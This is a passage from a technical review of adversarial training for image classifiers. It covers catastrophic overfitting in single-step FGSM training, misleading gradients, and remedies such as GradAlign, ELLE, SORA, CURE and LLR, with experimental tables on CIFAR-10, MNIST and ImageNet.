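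For this network, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient, as in the one-coordinate example. But for the Inception-ResNet, two gradient steps caused slightly more errors than the attack with a random start.

The random start also strengthened the attack on ordinary networks, raising the ordinary Inception v3's error rate from 70.5% to 80.0%. Tramèr and colleagues infer that losses are generally less smooth near data points. Part of the gain may come from overshooting less, because halving the step without a random start raised the error rate to 72.8%. The rest suggests that the loss of ordinary networks also curves close to the data, though with much milder consequences.

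Tramèr and colleagues also compared single-step and iterative attacks on 1,000 images. On the ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss, and the cosine between the two perturbations was 0.13. Training on single-step attacks lowered these figures to 7% and 0.02. Even the ordinary network's figures are far below the 100% and 1 that a constant gradient would give, though softmax can account for part of that gap.

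The trained network's gradient pointed in a poor direction. A flat loss can also mask gradients by making them too small to be useful, but that did not happen here, because the gradient was longer in the trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10).

Plots of the loss show that it curves sharply right beside an image, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss farther away. Each plot covers a plane through one image, with the trained network's signed gradient along one axis and the signed gradient of another Inception network along the other. The plots cover only a few images, so the averages over 1,000 images are stronger evidence that the effect is general.

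Perturbations from the trained network caused a 31.1% error rate on an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. Training had made the attack itself weaker. If the network had kept an informative gradient and only learned to recognise perturbed images, its perturbations should still have fooled other networks just as well.

The effect also varied sharply between images. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 correctly classified images and searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations, all partly aligned with the gradient. On the trained network, with ε of 10 or more, they found no such perturbations for about 80% of the images, but at least 90 for most of the others.

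### The same tests on MNIST

For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained several networks on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3, computed from the predicted label to prevent label leaking. The loss column gives FGSM's loss as a share of an iterative attack's loss, first for the ordinary version of each network and then for the adversarially trained one. The other columns give the adversarially trained version's error rates.

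| Network | Share of iterative attack's loss | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | Strongest transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17% → 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 25% → 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23% → 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional with tanh units | 25% → 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D, fully connected | 49% → 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

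Gradients became misleading even though the attack did not use the true label, so label leaking can't be the whole explanation. Network A also had a clear gap between direct and transferred attacks at ε = 0.3, where Papernot and colleagues had found almost none.

Network B was the only one that resisted FGSM computed from its own gradients no better than it resisted the other attacks. During training, it randomly drops a fifth of the input pixels, which varies the perturbations it trains on. Without this dropout, adding a random step before FGSM raised its error rate from 4.3% to 40.6%. Adding input dropout to the other networks helped only marginally.

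Tramèr and colleagues describe network D as very close to linear and therefore less prone to the degenerate solution. FGSM remained more effective on D than on the other networks, but D's gradient was still misleading, since a random step nearly doubled the network's error rate.

Training on the random-start attack didn't solve the problem either. Network A then classified more than 90% of the examples from that attack correctly, but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD.

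### Training on other networks' perturbations

If single-step training fails because the network can learn weights that weaken the attack, one remedy is to take perturbations from networks whose weights don't change. Tramèr and colleagues called this ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, they computed single-step perturbations on either the network being trained or a randomly chosen pretrained network. The network being trained can't weaken the pretrained networks' perturbations by curving its own loss near the data.

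The table gives results for Inception v3 on ImageNet. The transferred attacks include iterative ones and come from networks that Tramèr and colleagues did not use in training.

| Source of training perturbations | Clean error | One step, own gradient | Worst transferred attack | Share of iterative attack's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 19% |
| Itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 7% |
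| Itself and two other networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Itself and three other networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 18% |

Attacks using the network's own gradient caused more errors, partly because that gradient had become informative again and partly because the network had seen fewer of its own perturbations in training. The increase is therefore not entirely a loss of robustness. When three other networks supplied training perturbations, a single step reached almost the same share of the iterative attack's loss as on the ordinary network. Two gradient steps also became more effective than a random start followed by one step.

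Robustness to transferred attacks also improved. An Inception-ResNet v2 trained this way ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, in which attackers had no access to the defending networks. The gains were less consistent on MNIST, where training on perturbations from one other network raised network D's worst error rate on transferred attacks from 32.5% to 38.6%.

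The ImageNet networks, however, were about as vulnerable as before to iterative attacks that used their own gradients. Ensemble training had largely removed the extra non-linearity without making the networks robust, so the non-linearity had made FGSM less effective but had not caused the underlying vulnerability.

### The number of attack steps in training

Another remedy is to train on a stronger attack. Qin and colleagues trained the same Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, varying only the number of PGD steps. They measured the linearization error γ on training images throughout training, then tested robust accuracy with an attack that targets every wrong class.

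| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

When the number of attack steps used in training rose from two to four, γ fell about a hundredfold and robust accuracy rose from zero to nearly 46%. Increasing the number to sixteen added only 0.23 percentage points. This abrupt change fits two distinct solutions better than it fits gradual improvement. Plots of the loss around one test image are consistent with this, showing a highly non-linear surface after one-step training and a much smoother one after eight-step training.

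The hundredfold difference probably overstates the change in the logits, because a fragile network that makes confident mistakes has a large γ even if its logits are linear. Similar networks from Mądry and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the logits are nonlinear, since they classified over 90% of images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD.

Every run used the same architecture and data, so the choice of training attack produced the non-linearity. We can therefore infer little about ordinary networks from a large γ in a network trained on one-step attacks, because ordinary training never rewards a misleading gradient. Qin and colleagues did not include an ordinarily trained network in this comparison.

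The linear explanation led Goodfellow and colleagues to hope that future networks could use non-linear effects to resist adversarial perturbations. The networks trained with one or two steps were strongly non-linear near their training images, yet the attack fooled them on every test image. This shows that non-linearity near the data isn't a sufficient defence, though the experiment doesn't test the kinds of model Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind, such as radial basis function networks, which respond only to inputs close to stored patterns. Qin and colleagues went on to penalise γ during training instead.

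## Sudden loss of linearity during single-step training and penalties that prevent it

Tracking a network's accuracy during training shows when its gradients become misleading. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, did this for FGSM training and found that the change is abrupt. The network first becomes moderately robust to PGD. Then, within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy under PGD falls to 0%, while it resists FGSM better than before. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

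In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images. The network has overfitted to the single-step attack used in training, rather than to the training images as in ordinary overfitting. Wong and colleagues could therefore detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch, and stop training just before it happened.

They also avoided the collapse at the usual CIFAR-10 budget with little extra computation. They changed every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, took the FGSM step, then clipped the total change to the budget. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained in several ways at 8/255 and attacked with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

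| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
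| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues confirmed that the robustness from random starts was real by using formal verification, which doesn't rely on gradients, on small MNIST networks. They proved that 96.8% of images kept their classification under every attack within ε = 0.1 after FGSM training with random starts, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

But random starts often only postpone the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

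### The gradient before and after the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and the collapse came around epoch 23. The figures below are for test images.

| | Before the collapse | After |
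|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, PGD's average loss was never more than 5% above FGSM's, so a single step was close to the best attack PGD could find. This is good evidence that the gradient direction was nearly constant in a trained network at a common budget, though not that the network was exactly linear, since alignment was still below 1.

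Alignment was also high in the untrained ResNet-18, at 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that alignment is at least 0.5 in a random one-layer convolutional network with many filters and image patches, and close to 1 when ε is small. So FGSM is an effective attack at the start of training.

With more than two classes, softmax can change the direction of the loss gradient, but softmax alone is unlikely to explain the drop to 0.05. If the logits are affine and their gradients are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between the loss gradients at any two points is at least 0.5. A cosine of 0.05 suggests that the gradients of the logits themselves changed.

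Teymourian and colleagues measured what happens along the attack path, which gradient alignment doesn't show. They took a network that had collapsed and tested its accuracy under FGSM at many values of ε, including negative ones, which move the image the opposite way. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. In the opposite direction, it was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. Many images left the correct class and returned to it farther along the same line, which can't happen if the logits are affine there. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network resists perturbations of some sizes but not sizes in between.

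Linearity is lost over many batches, but the loss looks instantaneous because most researchers record it only once per epoch. Pan saved the weights every few dozen batches and measured the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's. The cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD fell only afterward. In a run by Teymourian and colleagues, gradient alignment began to drop about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

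The images lose robustness at different times. Of those that were robust at first, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image, and those with the smallest margins tended to lose it first. Weak iterative attacks can miss the collapse. After the collapse, Pan's network had 86% accuracy under three-step PGD, although ten-step PGD defeated it.

### A network with four filters

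Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four 3×3 filters, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a perturbation size of 10/255. Around epoch 6, gradient alignment and accuracy under PGD fell together, as in the ResNet. Catastrophic overfitting therefore does not require a deep network or many weights.

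One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours. Its weights and its output weights grew much larger than those of the other filters. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

A Laplace filter shows why this makes the gradient unstable. It has a weight of 4 on the central pixel and −1 on each of its four direct neighbours, so its output on a patch of uniform brightness is zero. Random noise of up to 10/255 per pixel typically moves the output by about 0.1, which is enough to determine whether the ReLU after the filter is on. The same noise also moves the output of a filter with nine equal weights and the same Euclidean norm by about 0.1, but that filter's output on a mid-grey patch is 6.7, so its ReLU stays on.

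In the trained network, the bias kept the Laplace filter's ReLUs off at most positions of a clean image, and random noise switched nearly half of them on. For a single filter with equal output weights and patches that don't overlap, gradient alignment is

n_both / √(n_clean · n_noisy),

where n_clean and n_noisy count the positions at which the ReLU is on without and with noise, and n_both counts those at which it is on in both cases. If 20 positions are on in the clean image, 500 with noise and 10 in both, the alignment is 0.1.

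In this experiment, the misleading gradient comes from nonlinearity in the network itself, not from the softmax. It is less clear whether large networks fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks and found none.

### Why random starts help

Wong and colleagues argued that random starts help because they make the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly −ε or ε, so a network can learn to be robust only to changes of that size. As evidence, they attacked a collapsed network with PGD and found more pixel changes with sizes between 0 and ε than when they attacked a robust network.

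Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by restricting a ten-step PGD attack to the same extreme values during training. The resulting networks had 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training. Training without intermediate values is therefore harmless if the attack finds a strong perturbation using only the extreme ones.

They proposed instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. For a step of size s, they prove that its expected Euclidean length is at most

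√d · √(ε²/3 + s²/2 − s³/(6ε)),

where d is the number of pixel values. The length of an FGSM perturbation is √d · ε. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the bound is 0.89 times that length, so training at 8/255 with a random start is similar to taking plain FGSM steps of about 7/255. Linear approximations are more accurate over shorter distances, so FGSM finds better perturbations there. The bound also explains why a step of 2ε fails. Such a step always carries every pixel to the edge of the budget, and the perturbation is as long as FGSM's.

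Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained with FGSM steps of 7/255 and no randomness. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 45.35%, close to the 45.60% from random starts and well above the 36.35% from full FGSM steps.

Shorter steps can't be the whole explanation, though. Random starts worked up to a budget of 9/255, where the expected perturbation is as long as a plain FGSM step of 8/255. Plain FGSM failed above 6/255. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, also point to N-FGSM, which prevents the collapse with perturbations larger than FGSM's. It adds noise of up to 2ε per pixel, and the noise alone is typically 1.15 times as long as an FGSM perturbation.

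The length explanation also poorly fits an experiment by Wong and colleagues on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They compared their random start with the older one from Tramèr and colleagues, which changes each pixel by exactly half the budget in a random direction. The typical changes per pixel in the table are calculated from the two settings, ignoring clipping to the valid pixel range. Accuracies are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations.

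| Random start | Step | Typical change per pixel | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±ε/2 | ε/2 | 0.71ε | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| ±ε/2 | ε | 0.79ε | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Anywhere from −ε to ε | ε/2 | 0.66ε | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Anywhere from −ε to ε | ε | 0.82ε | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

The best method here has the longest perturbations, but the type of start matters more than the length. This supports variety as an explanation, at least on MNIST.

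*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives another reason: random starts help training recover after a collapse. A gradient computed away from the clean image can still produce damaging perturbations, and training on them repairs the network. The paper tested this by replacing the random start with a few batches of PGD training whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust.

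None of these accounts explains a result on ImageNet at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training did not collapse and had 20.6% accuracy under PGD, while FGSM training with a random start collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%. They didn't repeat the run with other seeds, so the difference could be due to chance.

### GradAlign, SEAT and ELLE

If single-step training fails because the gradient stops being constant within the budget, a penalty on changes in the gradient should prevent the failure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, adds

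λ(1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)))

to the loss on FGSM examples, where η is random noise within the budget and λ sets the strength. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so a network can't reduce it simply by making its gradients smaller. To minimise it, training has to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights, a computation called double backpropagation, which made training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone.

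The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every run at 8/255 and 16/255, and even at 32/255. At 8/255, two-step PGD did slightly better than GradAlign with about half the computation, since it needs only three gradient calculations per batch, one more than FGSM. GradAlign did better at 16/255, where two-step PGD also collapsed in some runs.

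Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign did not significantly improve robustness when they applied it to ordinary training, without FGSM examples. A constant gradient makes FGSM a reliable attack, but the network becomes robust only by training on the examples FGSM produces.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalised the linearization error directly. They had observed that this error, averaged over the training set, jumps at the moment of collapse but stays negligible in TRADES, a multi-step method. Their method, SEAT, adds half the linearization error to the training loss. It also adds the error to the objective that the attack maximises, so the attack searches for points where the loss is high and poorly predicted by the linear approximation. A variant uses "flooding", which stops the training loss from falling below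 a set level.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Under AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with GradAlign | 46.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 |
| SEAT | 49.6% | 44.3% | 1.5 |
| SEAT with flooding | 50.9% | 45.8% | 1.5 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 49.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 |

All these networks are ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255. SEAT's lead over GradAlign shrinks from 2.8 points under PGD to 0.2 under AutoAttack, so part of its apparent robustness probably comes from gradients that hinder PGD. Li and Yu say that SEAT matches ten-step training in 3% of the time, but this compares 30 epochs of SEAT with 100 of TRADES. Per epoch, SEAT takes 11% as long as TRADES.

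Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They derive an upper bound on the linearization error from the size of the gradient, but the derivation assumes that the higher-order terms of the loss, which make up the linearization error, are negligible.

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid double backpropagation by using only values of the loss. Their penalty, ELLE, takes two random points a and b within the budget and a random point between them, a fraction t of the way from a to b. If the loss is affine, its value at the intermediate point is the weighted average of the values at the ends. ELLE penalises the squared difference:

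(ℓ((1 − t)a + tb) − (1 − t)ℓ(a) − tℓ(b))².

For a smooth loss, the magnitude of the difference inside the brackets is about ½t(1 − t)·|(a − b)ᵀH(a − b)|, where H is the input Hessian, so ELLE penalises curvature between random points. Because ELLE compares points a finite distance apart, it also measures the bends of a ReLU network, which the exact Hessian does not.

In a run at 8/255, ELLE's error, measured along random directions, rose suddenly when plain FGSM training collapsed. Random directions seem to work here because the collapse makes networks sensitive to noise in general, as the Laplace filter did. They would be poor at detecting curvature confined to a few adversarial directions.

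An adaptive version, ELLE-A, leaves the penalty off until the error exceeds its running average by two standard deviations, then switches it on at full strength and lets it decay. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| FGSM with ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| FGSM with ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.95% | 24.77% |

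ELLE made networks about as robust as GradAlign did, in less than half the training time. Adding ELLE to N-FGSM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.18% to 26.35% at 12/255. Networks trained with either penalty were still less robust than those trained with ten-step PGD, by more than six points at 16/255. Preventing the collapse makes FGSM usable, but a single step is still a weaker training attack at large budgets.

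### Is lost linearity the cause?

There is a fairly strong case that the loss of linearity causes the collapse in robustness. FGSM can't fail this badly while the gradient keeps its direction, the gradient starts to turn before robustness disappears, and penalties that keep it from turning prevent the collapse.

But networks can lose a good deal of linearity without collapsing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the error ELLE penalizes was about ten times higher under plain FGSM training than under ELLE in the first 15 epochs, before any collapse. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar and Selvam (2021) concluded from experiments with a simple neural network that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but isn't necessary.

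Penalties that don't constrain the gradient's direction can also prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalized only the gradient's length during FGSM training. This prevented the collapse at 8/255, with 46.69% accuracy under PGD, but was unreliable at 16/255.

A constant gradient direction thus rules out the collapse, while a changing one only makes it possible. That leaves open why training ends up with a network whose gradient misleads FGSM. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the reason in the data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, so that

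x̃ = x + βv(y),

where v(y) is the pattern for class y and β is its strength. The patterns are very easy to learn, but an attacker with a budget of ε can erase most of a pattern whose strength is close to ε.

They then trained networks with FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which training on the original images doesn't collapse. If the pattern was much weaker than ε, the network did not use it and became about as robust as usual. If it was much stronger, the network could use it and was highly robust. When its strength β was close to ε, training collapsed and accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Adding the pattern also caused collapse on other datasets, including a 100-class version of ImageNet, and in a larger network.

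To see what the networks had learned, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images with the correct patterns, no patterns, or the patterns of other classes. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, PGD training produced a network that used both the pattern and the rest of the image, while ordinary training produced one that used only the pattern. Under FGSM training, the network used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, then relied on the pattern alone. They describe the collapse as a shortcut in which the network becomes strongly non-linear, so that the training attack stops working and the network can return to easy features that would give a high loss under a working attack.

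This is the best evidence so far about what causes the collapse, because it comes from an intervention in conditions where the collapse does not otherwise occur. It shows that easy, fragile features can cause the collapse, though natural images may not contain features that act the same way. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) gives some support for a similar process on ordinary data. It found that after the collapse, networks had almost completely lost the features they had used for more than one class.

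Three papers from 2026 offer other explanations. Pan attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. Moving from robust weights to collapsed ones hardly changes the training loss, so training does little to undo the change. This better explains why the collapse persists than why it starts. Pan's argument treats the drift as random, but Pan acknowledges that it has a preferred direction in plain FGSM training. Something must therefore push the weights towards the collapse. The shortcut that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe could be that push, and it fits Pan's observation that accuracy on clean images rises during the collapse.

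*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* likens the collapse to a backdoor attack. It argues that the network develops a separate pathway that recognises the class from a pattern in the perturbation. One test added a term to the training objective to push each perturbation away from the average for its class. With this term, training with a random start ended with 21.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD instead of 0.00%. The paper's other evidence is harder to interpret because, after the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped completely by the paper's distance measure, which is odd if they reveal the class.

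A second remedy in the same paper, penalising weights far from their layer's average, also kept training stable. This penalty would have restrained the Laplace filter, whose weights had grown larger than the others, so the backdoor account and the loss of linearity may be two descriptions of the same change in the network.

Teymourian and colleagues blame the fixed length of the FGSM step. If the loss rises and then falls along the attack path, a full step carries the image past the peak to a point where the loss is low. Training then lowers the loss only near the end of the step, which makes the path more curved. Their method, SORA, adjusts the step to the curvature. It compares the gradient g before the step with the gradient g′ after it through the ratio

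v = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁.

The ratio v is the slope of the loss along the attack direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. It equals 1 if the slope is constant and is negative if the loss has started to fall. If the loss is quadratic along this direction and the step has length s, the loss peaks at a distance of s/(1 − v). For example, if the slope has reversed to half its original size, v is −0.5 and the peak is two thirds of the way along the step. SORA keeps a running average of v, uses it in this formula to set the maximum step for the next batch, and gives each pixel a random step up to that maximum.

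Unlike gradient alignment, the ratio v measures bending along the attack path. Teymourian and colleagues predict the collapse with PertAlign, the cosine between the same two gradients. Both measures need almost no extra computation, because training already computes one gradient for the attack and can obtain the other while updating the weights. In their comparison, PertAlign fell as early as gradient alignment did, and before ELLE's error changed. They report that SORA prevented the collapse on every dataset and architecture they tried, with the same settings throughout. SORA makes the attack work on a curved loss instead of penalising non-linearity.

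### Linearity penalties against other remedies

For most of these methods, the reported results come from the inventors' own set-ups. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented about twenty fast training methods to compare them under the same conditions. They ran each method three times, training for 100 epochs each time, and kept the version with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for some of the methods. Training took several times longer on Tiny-ImageNet, which has smaller images and fewer classes than ImageNet.

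| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 minutes |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 minutes |
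| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM has nonzero accuracy here only because Pan and Yao selected the best version from each run, which works like early stopping. The benchmark therefore measures both whether a network collapses and how accurate it gets before any collapse.

Linearity penalties are no longer the best methods by this standard. GradAlign is reliable, but N-FGSM achieves about the same robustness in a third of the time by adding more noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took ten hours, two hours longer than the PGD training it is meant to replace, and its model was less robust. LIET, which removes information about the label during training, came within half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10 and slightly surpassed it on Tiny-ImageNet.

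Pan later used the same benchmark to test a remedy based on weight drift. The remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. It doesn't work with plain FGSM training. Pan combined it with penalties on the difference between the logits for clean and perturbed images, which encourage the network to be flat as well as linear. The network trained with both had 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, the best results of any fast method on both datasets. With the penalties alone, half of the CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed.

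ELLE's low average on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 25.27 points, so at least one of the three runs must have failed. If the other two had equal accuracy, they reached about 47% under AutoAttack and the failed run about 3%. By the same calculation, the failed network still had about 47% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 37% under 50-step PGD. Its gradients were misleading even for 50-step PGD, and selecting versions by ten-step PGD did not reveal the failure.

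Abad Rocamora and colleagues had seen no such failure in their own tests, which included runs of 200 epochs. Pan and Yao trained all their networks with label smoothing, which changes the scale of the loss. ELLE's error depends on that scale, so the penalty may have been too weak. The penalty may also have failed because a loss can be nearly linear between random points and still have misleading gradients where an attack starts.

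## Penalties on curvature and non-linearity in place of adversarial training

GradAlign and ELLE keep FGSM reliable while a network trains on FGSM examples. Other researchers have penalised non-linearity without adversarial training, to see whether the penalty alone makes a network robust.

Adversarially trained networks have less curved losses than ordinary ones, but they also have shorter gradients and smaller logit gaps, and any of these differences could be related to their robustness. Comparing finished networks therefore can't show whether low curvature makes them robust or is only a by-product of their training. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, without training the network to classify perturbed images, and then attacked it. If such a network resists attack, the cause must be its low curvature or something else that the penalty changes.

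### CURE, a penalty on changes in the gradient

Their penalty, CURE, starts from the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the input Hessian H. Squaring the eigenvalues penalises large positive and negative ones alike, and the sum of the squares is

Σλᵢ² = trace(H²) = E‖Hz‖²,

where E is the average over vectors z of independent standard Gaussian numbers. This removes the need to compute any eigenvalues. With the finite-difference estimate of Hz, the average becomes

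E‖Hz‖² ≈ (1/h²) · E‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Averaging over many random directions would take too many gradients, and a single random direction mostly misses the few large eigenvalues. The loss gradient overlaps much more with the most curved direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore use only the FGSM direction, scaled to length 1:

z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖.

The training objective becomes

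ℓ(x) + c‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where the constant c absorbs the factor 1/h². The point x + hz enters only through its gradient, and nothing in the objective rewards the network for classifying that point correctly.

They took CIFAR-10 networks trained in the ordinary way and fine-tuned them with this objective for 20 epochs. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

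| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved 83% of the robustness of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one, though the comparison is approximate because the figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues. Penalising the change in gradient along the FGSM direction gave considerable robustness to PGD, whereas training on FGSM examples had left Mądry and colleagues' ResNet with none.

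The penalty acts on one direction per image, but curvature also fell in other directions. During fine-tuning, accuracy under PGD rose while the estimated size of the whole Hessian, computed from 100 random directions per image, decreased. By the end, the curvature profile closely resembled that of an adversarially fine-tuned network.

A penalty on gradients could also produce gradient masking, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried other attacks on the larger network. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that uses values of the loss instead of its gradient, left accuracy at 44.5%. If the gradients had been badly misleading, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did. The researchers suggest that the remaining gap to adversarial training comes from higher-order effects, which a penalty on second derivatives misses, or from poor choices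 of h and c.

### LLR, a penalty on the linearization error

Qin and colleagues penalise the linearization error γ instead. Their local linearity regularizer, LLR, comes from the bound given earlier, by which a perturbation δ within the budget changes the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). LLR adds both of these terms to the training loss:

aℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation for which the linear prediction is worst, and a, λ and μ are weights. For each batch, training goes through these steps:

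1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase the linearization error, returning to the budget after each one.
3. Use the result as δ* and compute the three terms of the objective there.
4. Update the network's weights.

Qin and colleagues replaced ReLUs with softplus units because their argument assumes a smooth loss. They also increased the budget gradually from zero during the first epochs.

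LLR is closer to adversarial training than it looks. On ImageNet at 4/255, the weights were a = 3, λ = 3 and μ = 6. Wherever the loss rises along δ* by more than a positive linear prediction, the objective simplifies to

3ℓ(x + δ*) + 3δ*·∇ℓ(x).

The first term is the loss on a perturbed image, as in adversarial training, and the second penalises the slope of the loss towards that image. CURE is therefore a cleaner test of whether low curvature can replace training on adversarial examples.

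The ImageNet results below are for ResNet-152 networks, tested on 1,000 images with an untargeted attack. "Denoising" is adversarial training of a network with extra layers that filter noise out of its features.

| Training | Budget | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Denoising | 4/255 | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
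| LLR | 4/255 | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| Denoising | 16/255 | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| LLR | 16/255 | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

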